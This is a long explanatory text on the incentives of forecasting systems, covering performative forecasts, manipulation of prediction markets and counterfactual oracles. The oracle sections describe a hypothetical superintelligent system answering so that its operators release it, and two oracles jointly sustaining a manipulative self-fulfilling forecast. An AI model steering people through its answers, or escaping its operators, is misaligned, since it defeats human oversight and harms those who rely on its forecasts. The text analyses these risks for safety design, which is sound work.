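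If nobody read the forecasts, the forecaster would answer 0.1 or 0.4, depending on the accounts, and its average loss would be 0.165. Without the accounts, it would answer 0.25 every time and its average loss would be 0.1875. Reading the accounts would reduce its loss by 0.0225, whereas causing alarm reduces it by a further 0.1175, about five times as much.

The four possible combinations are as follows.

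| Response incentive on the evidence | Control incentive on the outcome | Example | What users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The rain forecaster | Answers that follow the evidence and influence people only by informing them |
| Yes | Yes | The forecaster of companies that move halfway towards the announced figure | Answers that depend on the company's condition but exaggerate it, because this makes the outcome easier to predict |
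| No | Yes | The forecaster that announces 0.95 for sound and weak companies alike | No information about the company, and bankruptcies that the forecast causes |
| No | No | A system with no score | No reason to steer events, but no reason to answer correctly either |

Only the first combination gives users what they want from a question-answering system. The rain forecaster has it because forecasts don't affect the weather, but a bankruptcy forecaster has to be designed to have it.

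### Two repairs that fail

Giving the bankruptcy forecaster less information would remove its response incentive, which is worth keeping. *Agent Incentives* recommends withholding information in the case of a university that predicts applicants' grades. If the predictor can no longer see which high school an applicant attended, the diagram has no response incentive on race. Hiding the accounts from the bankruptcy forecaster deletes the dotted arrow into the answer but leaves the path from the answer through the world state to the score.

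In the example with sound and weak companies, a forecaster without the accounts would have an expected loss of 0.1875 if it answered 0.25, and 0.0475 if it caused alarm by answering 0.95. It would still choose 0.95. Hiding the accounts prevents the forecaster from saying anything useful about a company, but it doesn't remove the incentive to cause a bankruptcy.

The other simple repair is to remove the score, for instance by giving the system zero whatever happens. Every policy is then optimal, including one that always answers 0.5, so there is no response incentive. There is also no control incentive, because the score stays zero however the company reacts. This protects the company from a forecaster seeking a better score, but it also removes the incentive to forecast correctly. A zero score can still be useful if the system receives a real score for other answers, which is the idea behind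 erasing some answers before anyone reads them.

Both repairs fail because the control incentive depends on two arrows that users need. The first, from the answer to the world state, exists because people read the forecast and act on it. The second, from the world state to the score, exists because the score checks the forecast against what happened. If a design cut the first arrow for every answer, nobody would ever use the forecasts, and if it cut the second without a substitute, nothing would check them. To keep only the response incentive, a design must either prevent the two arrows from applying to the same answer or check the answer against something the answer cannot influence.

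## Prediction markets whose traders can affect the event

A prediction market is a forecasting system in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents therefore works as a forecast of about 30 per cent. Traders who think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is lower by selling, and their trades move the price to reflect what they know. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, put combined monthly trading on two large platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, at about $24 billion in April 2026, up from under $5 billion in September 2025.

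The payout gives traders a response incentive on evidence about the event. But it depends only on the outcome, not on what caused it, and traders can affect the outcome in more ways than the bankruptcy forecaster, which could only announce a figure. A trader can vote, work slowly, threaten a witness or heat a thermometer with a lighter.

### From the trade to the payout

To decide who won, an exchange consults a *settling source*, such as an official temperature reading, a news report or a feed of share prices. The diagram for one trader, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, looks like this:

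```
evidence ····> trade and other actions -----------+
                  |              |                |
                  v              v                v
                event ---> settling source ---> payout
```

The decision node includes the trade, which is the trader's forecast, and anything else the trader does before the contract settles. The arrow from this node directly to the payout represents the number of contracts bought and their price.

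The trader can affect the payout by influencing the source that settles the market, either directly or by changing the event. The diagram therefore admits a control incentive on both the event and the source. Because the event affects the payout only through the source, a trader who can dictate what the source records can't increase the payout further by changing the event.

Someone who holds 1,000 contracts, each paying $1 if an event happens, gains $10 in expected payout for every percentage point by which the event becomes more likely. Squared error gives a forecaster reason to make the outcome more certain in either direction, but a contract holder wants one particular outcome and profits most if it was unlikely. At 30 cents each, $300 buys contracts that will pay $1,000 if the event happens. At one cent each, if enough are for sale, it buys contracts that will pay $30,000.

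*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) distinguishes manipulating the price from manipulating the outcome. In earlier laboratory markets that the paper cites, other traders anticipated a manipulator's biased orders and discounted them. Attempts to manipulate prices in real markets moved them only briefly. Pushing a price away from the truth lets other traders profit by pushing it back. They have no such incentive to resist someone who changes the outcome, and those who notice in time will buy the same side.

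### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Evidence of outcome manipulation was scarce for a long time. In 2019 Di and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown in practice that voters change their votes to win a bet. Recent cases involve smaller events that one person can decide, or records that one person can alter.

On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call about the company's quarterly results by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had staked $84,000 on which words people would speak during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Any speaker on a call can settle such a market by what he says, but only one who holds contracts gains from the payout and so has a control incentive on his own words. The other traders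 can't tell whether a speaker holds any.

In the second case, the event had already happened, and bettors put pressure on the journalist who reported it. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. Polymarket had a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Fox News put the bet at $14 million and described messages asking Fabian to write that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen. Fabian (2026) recounted death threats in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that he had told an interviewer he considered revising the report, and that at least one bettor had offered him a share of the profits. He left the report unchanged and went to the police. NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats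 After Reporting Missile Strike* reported that Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities.

In the third case, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris rose sharply and quickly fell again on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, as DL News reported. An anonymous Polymarket user who had bet that the highest temperature in Paris on 15 April would be 22 degrees collected $21,398, according to a 2026 Philadelphia Inquirer article on weather betting. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that total betting on each day was more than double the usual volume for such contracts that month.

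Michigan Public (2026) reported that local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause and that the trader then deleted the account. The French weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station, found physical signs on one instrument and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. The authorities were still investigating in late April. Newswav noted that the popular theory that someone used a hair dryer was unverified.

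If someone did heat the sensor, that didn't make Paris warmer. The diagram for that contract has an arrow from the trader to the reading but none to the weather, so it admits a control incentive only on the reading. In the rain example, a prankster who pushed the barometer needle spoiled one forecast. Here the instrument's reading determines the contract's outcome, so a trader can profit by changing it.

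Dai and colleagues measured how often traders act on a control incentive, which single incidents can't show, using a contract that Polymarket launched on 12 February 2026. The contract pays if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, according to an automatic feed that averages prices from major exchanges. A trader can move that price by buying or selling Bitcoin. After the launch, net orders on Binance, the largest of those exchanges, jumped by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each window. In windows where the contract was close to even and a small price change could decide it, the jump was 3.9 times as large as in other windows. About a quarter of the price movement in those close windows also reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the orders did not reflect news.

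Dai and colleagues then flagged as suspect the tenth of windows with the largest late burst of orders relative to the window's own trading, regardless of who won. In normal windows, a side the market gave a 90 to 100 per cent chance lost 1 per cent of the time. Such a side lost 34 per cent of the time when a late burst ran against it. Over two months, 821 of about 243,000 trading accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect windows and broke even in the others, while retail traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows.

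The researchers selected the 821 accounts by profit, so some may merely have been lucky, and the data don't show anyone's intent. The most likely innocent explanation is that dealers were buying Bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they had sold. But dealers have hardly any risk to offset when a contract is almost decided, and the late orders reversed the expected outcome of many such contracts.

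On 14 August 2026 Polymarket switched to settling on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts had made $7.4 million in the suspect windows over the 79 days before the change, but made only $8,000 over an equal period afterwards. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because accounts chosen for past winnings would probably have done worse anyway. Stronger evidence is that the late bursts largely disappeared, and those that remained no longer changed who won. The diagram is the same, since traders can still buy Bitcoin, but the effect of their orders on the settlement price had become too weak to be worth exploiting.

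### What exchanges and regulators require

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, supervises the exchanges that list these contracts. An exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it must also prevent manipulation, price distortion and disruption of settlement, and enforce rules against abusive trading. The exchange can certify a new contract itself or ask the CFTC to approve it. Either way, it must explain how the contract settles and why it is hard to manipulate. Self-certification leaves much of the checking to the exchange, which earns money from trading.

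On 12 March 2026 the CFTC issued its first guidance on manipulation in prediction markets, asking exchanges to consult it before opening markets vulnerable to it (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026). According to the law firm Akin, CFTC staff were concerned about contracts that settle on the action of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decision. A contract on which words a chief executive will use also settles on one person's action.

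Two final rules followed late in the year. The first, dated 23 November, sets permanent requirements for reporting data on certain event contracts and replaces staff letters dating back to 2017. It comes with a guidebook on information that identifies traders, and some of the rule's requirements take effect only in July 2027 or later, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Better records may help investigators find out who held a contract, but only after the event.

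The second, which the CFTC approved on 4 December, limits contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming that are contrary to the public interest. It takes effect 60 days after approval, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule defines gaming as the game itself, which may help the exchanges in their dispute with states that treat sports contracts as illegal gambling. When the rule keeps a contract off the market, it removes both the control incentive and the forecast. In the same week the CFTC proposed further rules against dishonest markets and fraud, which are not yet in force.

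### Paying more for the good outcome

In 2003, the United States Congress stopped a planned market in terrorist attacks for fear that it would give terrorists a reason to attack. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, treated that fear as a problem in the design of scoring rules. Their other example is a company whose in-house market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive to harm the principal, meaning the person or organisation that pays for the forecast.

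Suppose a company asks an employee for the probability $p$ that a product will ship on time. The employee reports $q$ and receives $S_1(q)$ if it ships on time and $S_0(q)$ if it doesn't. If the report is honest, the expected reward is

$$G(p) = p\,S_1(p) + (1-p)\,S_0(p).$$

For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in $p$. A proper scoring rule makes the honest report best, so $G$ equals the highest of these lines at each $p$. This makes $G$ convex, meaning it never bends downwards. The slope of $G$ at $p$ is $S_1(p) - S_0(p)$, the extra payment for shipping on time. An employee who can shift the probability therefore gains by moving it in whichever direction $G$ rises.

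If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, then $G(p) = 1 - p(1-p)$, which is lowest at one half and rises towards both ends. The company needs a $G$ that never falls as the launch becomes more likely. One rule with this property pays $2q - q^2$ if the product ships on time and $-q^2$ if it doesn't, so the employee owes money when it is late. The expected reward is

$$p(2q-q^2) - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

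The penalty for misreporting, $(q-p)^2$, is the same as the rain forecaster's, so the rule is proper, and $G(p) = p^2$.

| Probability of shipping on time | Expected reward, 1 minus squared error | Expected reward, principal-aligned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An employee who believes the launch has a 0.3 chance of success can raise the expected squared-error reward from 0.79 to 1 by sabotaging the launch and forecasting failure. Helping the project until the chance is 0.5 would lower that reward to 0.75. Under the aligned rule, sabotage lowers the expected reward by 0.09, and the same help raises it by 0.16.

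The aligned rule is the squared-error reward with a fine of 1 for a late launch. The fine depends only on the outcome, so it can't change which report is best, and a designer can add such a payment to any proper rule. The squared-error reward is never more than 1 higher for a late launch than for an on-time one, so a fine of 1 is always enough to cancel the reward for sabotage.

The employee still has a control incentive on the launch, but now only to make it succeed. Raising the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 earns 0.0075, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.0925, so the employee has the least reason to help the projects in most trouble. The response incentive on evidence remains, because no other report does as well as the honest one.

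### Where alignment stops working

The aligned rule rewards whatever the settling source records, so an employee who can mark a late product as shipped has reason to do so. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extends the idea from probabilities to quantities. In its model, a manager predicts how long a task will take, using what the worker knows, and the worker then chooses how fast to work. The paper excludes false reports of completion by assuming that workers can delay a finished task but can't claim that an unfinished one is complete.

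If both rewards depended only on squared error, the two could agree to predict ten days and take exactly ten, even when the worker could finish in seven. Bacon and colleagues' rules prevent this by also penalizing time. One rule, for tasks of at most 20 days, gives both people $2xq - q^2 - 40x$ points when the prediction is $q$ days and the task takes $x$. An honest prediction still earns the highest expected score. With a prediction of ten days, finishing on day 7 scores −240 and waiting until day 10 scores −300.

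These rules also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose instead that announcing $q$ moves the probability from $p$ halfway towards $q$, as in the model of bankruptcy forecasts from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The aligned rule's expected reward becomes $2q \cdot \frac{p+q}{2} - q^2 = pq$, which is highest at $q = 1$ for every $p$ above zero, so the employee announces certain success whatever the evidence shows. The launch becomes more likely, as the company wishes, but the response incentive has disappeared and the company learns nothing about the launch's chances. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model that also includes audits.

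Cost is a further obstacle when there are many forecasters. A common design for in-house markets is the *market scoring rule*, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, which pays each trader the score of their report minus the score of the previous report. The intermediate scores cancel when these payments are added up, so the company owes only the difference between the last score and the first, and its total cost need not rise with the number of traders.

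The aligned rule loses its alignment when traders are paid score differences. A trader who lowers the forecast from 0.8 to 0.3 then loses 0.45 if the product ships and gains 0.55 if it doesn't, so sabotage is profitable again. To prevent this, the company has to give every trader who might lower the forecast a separate stake in success, and the total cost grows with the number of such traders. Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal an amount proportional to $n$ times the cost of a mechanism without that property. They find a similar overpayment when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters' possible actions are restricted.

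A public exchange has no principal to pay this cost. Traders win money from one another, so for everyone who gains if the event happens, someone else gains if it doesn't. The public would also have to agree on which outcome is better. That is easy for a terrorist attack, but people don't agree on whether Bitcoin should rise in the next five minutes.

An ordinary market may still be harmless if traders would lose more by interfering than they would earn from it. Di and colleagues model two employees who decide every week whether to work hard on a project while trading on whether it will succeed. When the employees lose or gain something from effort itself, within a certain range, both report honestly and work as hard as they would have without the market. If they lose by working hard, neither works hard, with or without the market. If hard and lazy work are equally good for them apart from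 the market, it can distort both their effort and their reports. The result covers two traders over two or four rounds, and it requires the stakes to be small compared with what a trader would lose by interfering. An employer can cap the stakes in an office market, but on a public platform the reward for a false reading grows with the number of people willing to bet against it.

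## Scoring only the answers nobody reads: the counterfactual oracle

Every price in a prediction market is public and every trade pays according to the outcome, so the forecasts that influence people also earn money. The owner of a question-answering system can separate influence from reward by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed such a system in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* and called it a *counterfactual oracle*, because it forecasts what would happen if its answer stayed secret.

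The counterfactual oracle addresses a more drastic danger than a bankruptcy. In the scenario, an arbitrarily intelligent system can affect the world only through its answers, and at least one possible answer would lead its operators to release it, after which it would get the highest possible reward. A system with an ordinary score would give that answer. Switching the system off before anyone reads the answer removes the motive, but a system that never receives a score has no reason to answer correctly. The counterfactual oracle is therefore scored only on a small random sample of its answers, which people are kept from reading.

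### The procedure and its best answer

For a forecast of whether a company will fail within a year, the procedure has four steps:

1. The system reads the company's accounts and gives a probability of failure.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, which it does with some small probability, such as 1 in 100. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an *erasure*.
3. If there is no erasure, the system gets a score of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
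4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic process stores it, waits a year, looks up whether the company failed, and gives the system its score.

Write $E$ for the erasure and $I_E$ for a number that is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If $R$ is the score that the answer would ordinarily earn, the system receives

$$R' = I_E \cdot R.$$

An answer that frightens lenders or persuades an operator to release the system therefore scores zero, because the score is fixed before anyone reads the answer.

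Under squared error, the best answer follows from the same algebra as for the rain forecaster. Let $h$ be the probability of an erasure, $q$ the answer, and $p_E$ the probability that the company fails given that an erasure has happened. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R'] = -h\left[(q-p_E)^2 + p_E(1-p_E)\right].$$

Nobody reads $q$ during an erasure, so $p_E$ does not depend on $q$. The best answer is therefore $q = p_E$, the probability of failure when nobody reads the forecast. The size of $h$ does not change the best answer, because $h$ multiplies the whole expression. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the result for any quantity $F$ and any proper scoring rule, where the best answer is the expected value $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$. A single erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together.

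The choice among proper scoring rules matters less here than it did for the employee who could sabotage a product launch. A fine for a late launch changed which outcome that employee had reason to bring about. A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so a payment that depends only on the outcome can't change the best answer.

In the first bankruptcy example, where alarmed lenders raise the probability of failure from 0.1 to 0.95, an ordinary forecaster announces 0.95. The counterfactual oracle announces 0.1, because a hidden forecast cannot alarm lenders. Its expected loss during an erasure is 0.09. In the other 99 cases out of 100, lenders read 0.1 and stay calm, so the forecast is correct then too.

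The design also restores the incentive to read the accounts. When some companies are sound and others weak, the ordinary forecaster announces 0.95 for both, but the counterfactual oracle reports 0.1 or 0.4 depending on what the accounts show. For the companies whose probability of failure moves halfway towards the announced figure, the oracle reports the original probability, which is also the only self-consistent forecast.

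### Read mode and reward mode

Everitt and colleagues analysed the design in 2019 as a biased coin flip between two modes, each with its own influence diagram. In *read mode*, people read the answer and the score is zero. Applied to the bankruptcy forecast, the diagram loses both arrows into the score:

```
finances ----> accounts ····> answer        score (always 0)
   |                            |
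   |                            v
   +---------------------> world state
```

In *reward mode*, nobody reads the answer, so the diagram loses the arrow from the answer to the world state instead:

```
finances ----> accounts ····> answer ----> score
   |                                         ^
   |                                         |
   +---------------------> world state ------+
```

This is the rain diagram with different labels. The company, like the weather, does not react to the forecast.

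Under the 2019 test, value of control, the forecaster has an incentive to control the world state in reward mode. The world state has a directed path to the score, so the forecaster would do better if it could set the world state. Everitt and colleagues therefore described the design as one in which the system lacks the ability to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so. *Agent Incentives* includes that ability in its definition of a control incentive. Neither mode has a directed path from the answer through the world state to the score, so under this definition there is no control incentive on the world state in either mode.

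Only reward mode gives the forecaster a response incentive on the accounts. In read mode its score is always zero, so every policy is optimal. People use the forecast only in read mode, but the forecaster has to choose its answer without knowing the mode, so the answer they read is the one it chose to score well in reward mode.

A single diagram with the mode as an extra chance node has arrows from the answer to the world state and from the world state to the score, because each applies in one of the modes. The graph therefore admits a control incentive, and we need the model's actual functions to rule one out. Suppose the forecaster answers 0.1 but the company reacts as if the answer had been 0.95. In an erasure, the company reacts to neither figure, so the expected loss is still 0.09. Without an erasure, the score is zero whatever the company does. The change in the company's reaction doesn't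 affect the expected score, so this model has no control incentive. Everitt and colleagues list this as a general weakness of influence diagrams, which are poor at representing situations where the value of one node changes which arrows exist.

A third diagram avoids the problem by showing the read and unread worlds side by side. In their other 2019 paper, on safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues used a *twin network*, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994 for reasoning about counterfactuals. The two worlds share the same background causes and differ only in whether anyone reads the answer:

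```
   +----------------> actual world state
   |                            ^
   |                            |
finances ----> accounts ····> answer ----> score
   |                                         ^
   |                                         |
   +----------> unread world state ----------+
```

Of the two world states, the answer affects only the actual one, and the score depends only on the unread one. No directed path runs from the answer through either world state to the score, so the graph alone rules out a control incentive on both. The accounts are still a requisite observation, because the finances affect both the accounts and the unread world state.

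| Diagram | Response incentive on the accounts | Value of control on the world state | Control incentive on the world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary public forecast | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Read mode | None | None | None |
| Reward mode | Admits | Admits | None |
| Twin network | Admits | None on the actual state; admits on the unread state | None on either |

The twin network shows the design's goal, and the coin flip is a way to achieve it. Whether a real system matches the network depends on the coin flip working as described.

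### What the coin flip has to guarantee

The forecaster must not be able to tell which mode it is in. If it could, it would still have reason to answer 0.1 in reward mode, but any answer would be optimal in read mode. Its published forecasts could then be worthless even though its scores would be excellent.

A pattern in the questions can reveal the mode just as well as a signal can. Suppose operators never hide answers about bridges because they think the warnings are too important. Those answers are then never scored, so the forecaster has no incentive to get them right. Every kind of question therefore needs some chance of having its answer hidden.

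Erasure must also not depend on the answer. Squared-error scores are never above zero, so the zero given for a read answer is the best score the forecaster can get. If someone always rescued alarming forecasts from erasure because they were newsworthy, announcing 0.95 would guarantee a score of zero, while announcing 0.1 would risk a loss of 0.09 once in every hundred forecasts. The forecaster would again have reason to cause the bankruptcy.

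Adding 1 to the score for hidden answers reverses this preference. A hidden answer of 0.1 then scores 0.91 on average, and an answer that is never erased scores 0. The forecaster would then have reason to make erasure more likely, which is less dangerous but could still distort its answers. Adding a constant to a score usually doesn't affect incentives, but it does here because the forecaster receives the constant only in reward mode. A better safeguard is to make the random draw before the answer exists and let nobody override it.

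Finally, the automatic process has to be able to find out what happened. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if, after an erasure, someone actually tries the treatment and the process records the result. Questions about the distant future are impractical because training would have to wait too long for the outcome. Everitt and colleagues give the example of policies meant to produce a healthy climate in 100 years. The process must also be safe from manipulation by the answer itself, which is harder to ensure for a long text than for a single probability.

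Even when the coin flip works perfectly, hidden answers can cause harm. Suppose a bridge will collapse with probability 0.6 if no one is warned and with probability 0.05 after a repair. If engineers ask about 1,000 such bridges and the oracle hides one answer in 100, ten bridges get no warning. About six of them collapse, compared with 0.5 on average if the engineers had received those warnings. Hiding fewer answers would reduce this harm but slow training, because the forecaster learns only from hidden answers. At 1 in 100, getting 500 scores takes 50,000 questions.

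### Erasing the answer only in the planning model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, avoids withholding real warnings by erasing answers only in the model the system uses to plan. His oracle learns a model of the world from its observations, then makes an altered copy, the *planning world*, in which people always see a blank screen instead of an answer. It calculates which answer would be the most accurate forecast in the planning world and displays that answer on a real screen.

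For the bridge, the system predicts that engineers who see a blank screen will do nothing and that the bridge will then collapse with probability 0.6. The system displays its forecast for every bridge, so the real engineers read 0.6 and repair this one. The planning world has the same diagram as reward mode, with a predicted world state in place of the real one, so the incentive tests give the same results.

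The system has to predict what follows a blank screen, but its record contains no blank screens. Holtman notes that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem, and he compares them to exploration, in which a learning system tries unusual actions to see what happens. His own suggestion is to use past occasions when people received the answer to a different question. If engineers were asking about another bridge that week, they had no forecast for this one, just as if the screen had been blank.

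That record may be misleading if people choose their questions for a reason. Engineers are more likely to ask about bridges that already worry them, so the bridges they didn't ask about are probably safer, and an estimate based on those would underestimate the risk. Real erasures don't have this bias because a random device picks them from the questions people ask. Holtman's variant delivers the warnings that the original design withholds, but the accuracy of its answers depends on how well the system has learned to predict a situation it has not seen.

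### A useful warning can be a wrong forecast

The oracle announces a 0.6 probability of collapse, engineers repair the bridge, and the probability falls to 0.05. The expected squared error of the published forecast is

$$(0.6-0.05)^2 + 0.0475 = 0.35,$$

compared with 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05. About one in twenty of the bridges that received this warning will collapse, so anyone who checks the published forecasts against events will conclude that the oracle overstates the risk twelvefold. To see that it is well calibrated, they would have to look at the hidden answers, where about 60 per cent of the bridges collapse.

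Armstrong and O'Rourke showed the same effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company made 70 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network learned only from erasures, when its predictions were hidden. Its error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. By their formula, even a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions.

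Whether this is a fault depends on why people asked for the forecast. Holtman notes that when we ask about future risks, we want forecasts that help us prevent what they predict. The engineers need to know how dangerous the bridge is if they do nothing, and the forecast of 0.6 gives them that estimate.

A forecaster scored on published answers would serve its readers worse. Suppose engineers repair any bridge whose forecast probability of failure is 0.2 or more. No forecast is then self-consistent, since a forecast below 0.2 leads to a failure probability of 0.6 and any other forecast leads to 0.05. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 0.2, the lowest that triggers a repair, which reflects the engineers' rule rather than the state of the bridge.

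The error matters to an investor who wants to know next year's profit. The right answer for the company above is 10.5, since publishing that figure makes it come true, but the oracle predicts 6. The same paper describes a second design that restricts the system to a short list of safe answers. For that design, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not people learn it. "Which of these companies will make the largest profit?" is such a question in their experiment, because publishing the prediction only increases the leader's profit. An investor could safely ask a counterfactual oracle that question even though it underestimates the profit of every profitable company.

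### Whether the unread world is the wrong world

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Someone who asks a question knows that they will read the answer, so the assumption is false. He argues that if the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. He would ask instead what will happen once someone has read the answer.

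His startup example shows how large the difference can be. If the founder and her investors receive no answer, the startup succeeds with probability 0.4, so a counterfactual oracle would announce 0.4. Under his reaction curve, that announcement lowers the probability to about 0.31, so the founder hears a forecast that is too high. Announcing 0.31 would lower the probability to about 0.23, and repeating the process would take it down to 0.1.

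The best reply is that the unread world actually occurs in one case out of every hundred in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, so the forecast is an ordinary conditional probability that one can check against those cases. The question about the unread world also has a single answer, whereas Heitzig's question has three for the startup, which lets the system choose among them. His remedy, described in a later section, is to report a set of values by a fixed rule. Every set the rule can produce includes the value for the unread world.

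Readers of a forecast may also know better than the forecaster how they will react to it. The engineers know they will repair the bridge, so they don't need the oracle to account for the repair. An investor can't easily predict how other investors will react, so Heitzig's objection is stronger in that case. The objection shows that the counterfactual oracle can't answer some questions people want to ask, including what will happen after they have read the answer, but it doesn't show that the oracle has an incentive to manipulate them.

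### Several oracles and repeated questions

Manipulation can return if people hear another forecast when the first one is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the events that the first and second oracles' answers are erased. The first oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$, which accounts for people probably reading the second oracle's answer. The users want $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expected value when they read neither answer. Holtman's variant has the same problem if people in the planning world turn to another oracle whenever their screen is blank.

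Even if every user follows this advice, several organisations may run oracles of their own. Forum discussion in 2019 raised the possibility that several such systems, each with its own random device, could learn from one another's published answers and end up making manipulative forecasts. The design resembles normal machine learning more closely than its name suggests. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes it as a system that keeps learning while in use, from a random selection of the questions it receives. Dai also connects it to Paul Christiano's *counterfactual oversight*, which applies the idea to systems that imitate people.

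This can happen in the bankruptcy example. Suppose two oracles forecast the same company, each hides one answer in 100 independently, and lenders withdraw if either published forecast is 0.5 or more. If both oracles answer 0.1, neither has reason to change. But if the second oracle's answer is 0.9415, lenders will see it in 99 per cent of the first oracle's erasures. The company then fails with probability

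$$0.99 \times 0.95 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.9415,$$

so the first oracle's best answer is also 0.9415. The same holds in reverse, and both oracles go on announcing a bankruptcy that they jointly cause. Their expected loss in an erasure is 0.055, lower than the 0.09 they would have if both answered 0.1.

The incentive tests don't detect this because they hold the other oracle's answer fixed. Neither oracle can affect the outcome that determines its own score, so neither has a control incentive. Influence diagrams also assume that a decision-maker considers only what its choice causes, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Two identical oracles that each treated their own answer as evidence of the other's would have a reason to choose the alarming pair of answers, which gives both a better score.

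In other cases, the oracles can drift away from predicting what would happen if nobody read a prediction, without either being able to foresee it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment, for example, two oracles predict the profit of a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction. Both start by predicting 6. When the first oracle's answer is erased, investors usually still see the second oracle's 6 and the company makes 7.8, so the first oracle learns to predict about 7.8. The second oracle learns the same thing, and their predictions rise together to about 10.4, almost the self-consistent forecast of 10.5. This happens to make the published forecast more accurate for this company, but the argument for the oracles' safety depends on their predicting what would happen if nobody read a prediction, and they no longer do.

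A shared random device solves the problem by making both oracles hide their answers to the same question at the same time. The lenders then see no forecast during an erasure, and the best answer is 0.1 again. This is easy for one organisation with several oracles. Competing organisations would have to agree on which questions to hide and when, and if one refused, the others' hidden answers would be less useful as a sample of what happens when nobody sees a forecast.

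Asking the same oracle repeatedly creates a similar problem. If people read a forecast of 0.95 this week and lenders withdraw, they will still be gone next week, so a high forecast will then be correct even if it is erased. An oracle rewarded only for its current score has no incentive to start this process, but one also rewarded for later scores does, because a company that has already failed is easy to forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the task to be *episodic*, meaning that the system's reward depends only on the current round of questions.

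A diagram of one decision cannot show whether training produces a system that ignores later rounds. An owner can reduce the risk by asking about each company only once, but then users could not get updated forecasts.

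## Scoring against a model's estimate instead of the event

The counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, and some of those are warnings that people needed. Its owner also has to wait for each outcome before scoring the answer. A designer can avoid both problems by scoring every answer immediately against an estimate of the event. The answer may still influence the event, but that influence no longer affects the score. *Agent Incentives* describes this fix for a system that recommends posts on social media.

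### A recommender that gains from changing its users

The recommender chooses posts for a user, using a model of the user's opinions, and is scored on the number of clicks. The posts may change those opinions, which then affect what the user clicks on. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests without making the user easier to predict, a danger that the computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned about.

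```
original opinions ---> user model ····> posts shown ----> clicks
        |                                    |              ^
        |                                    v              |
        +-------------------------> influenced opinions ----+
```

This is the bankruptcy diagram with different labels. A directed path runs from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the influenced opinions. It also admits a response incentive on the user model and the original opinions. The user model is a requisite observation because the original opinions affect both the model and, later, the clicks.

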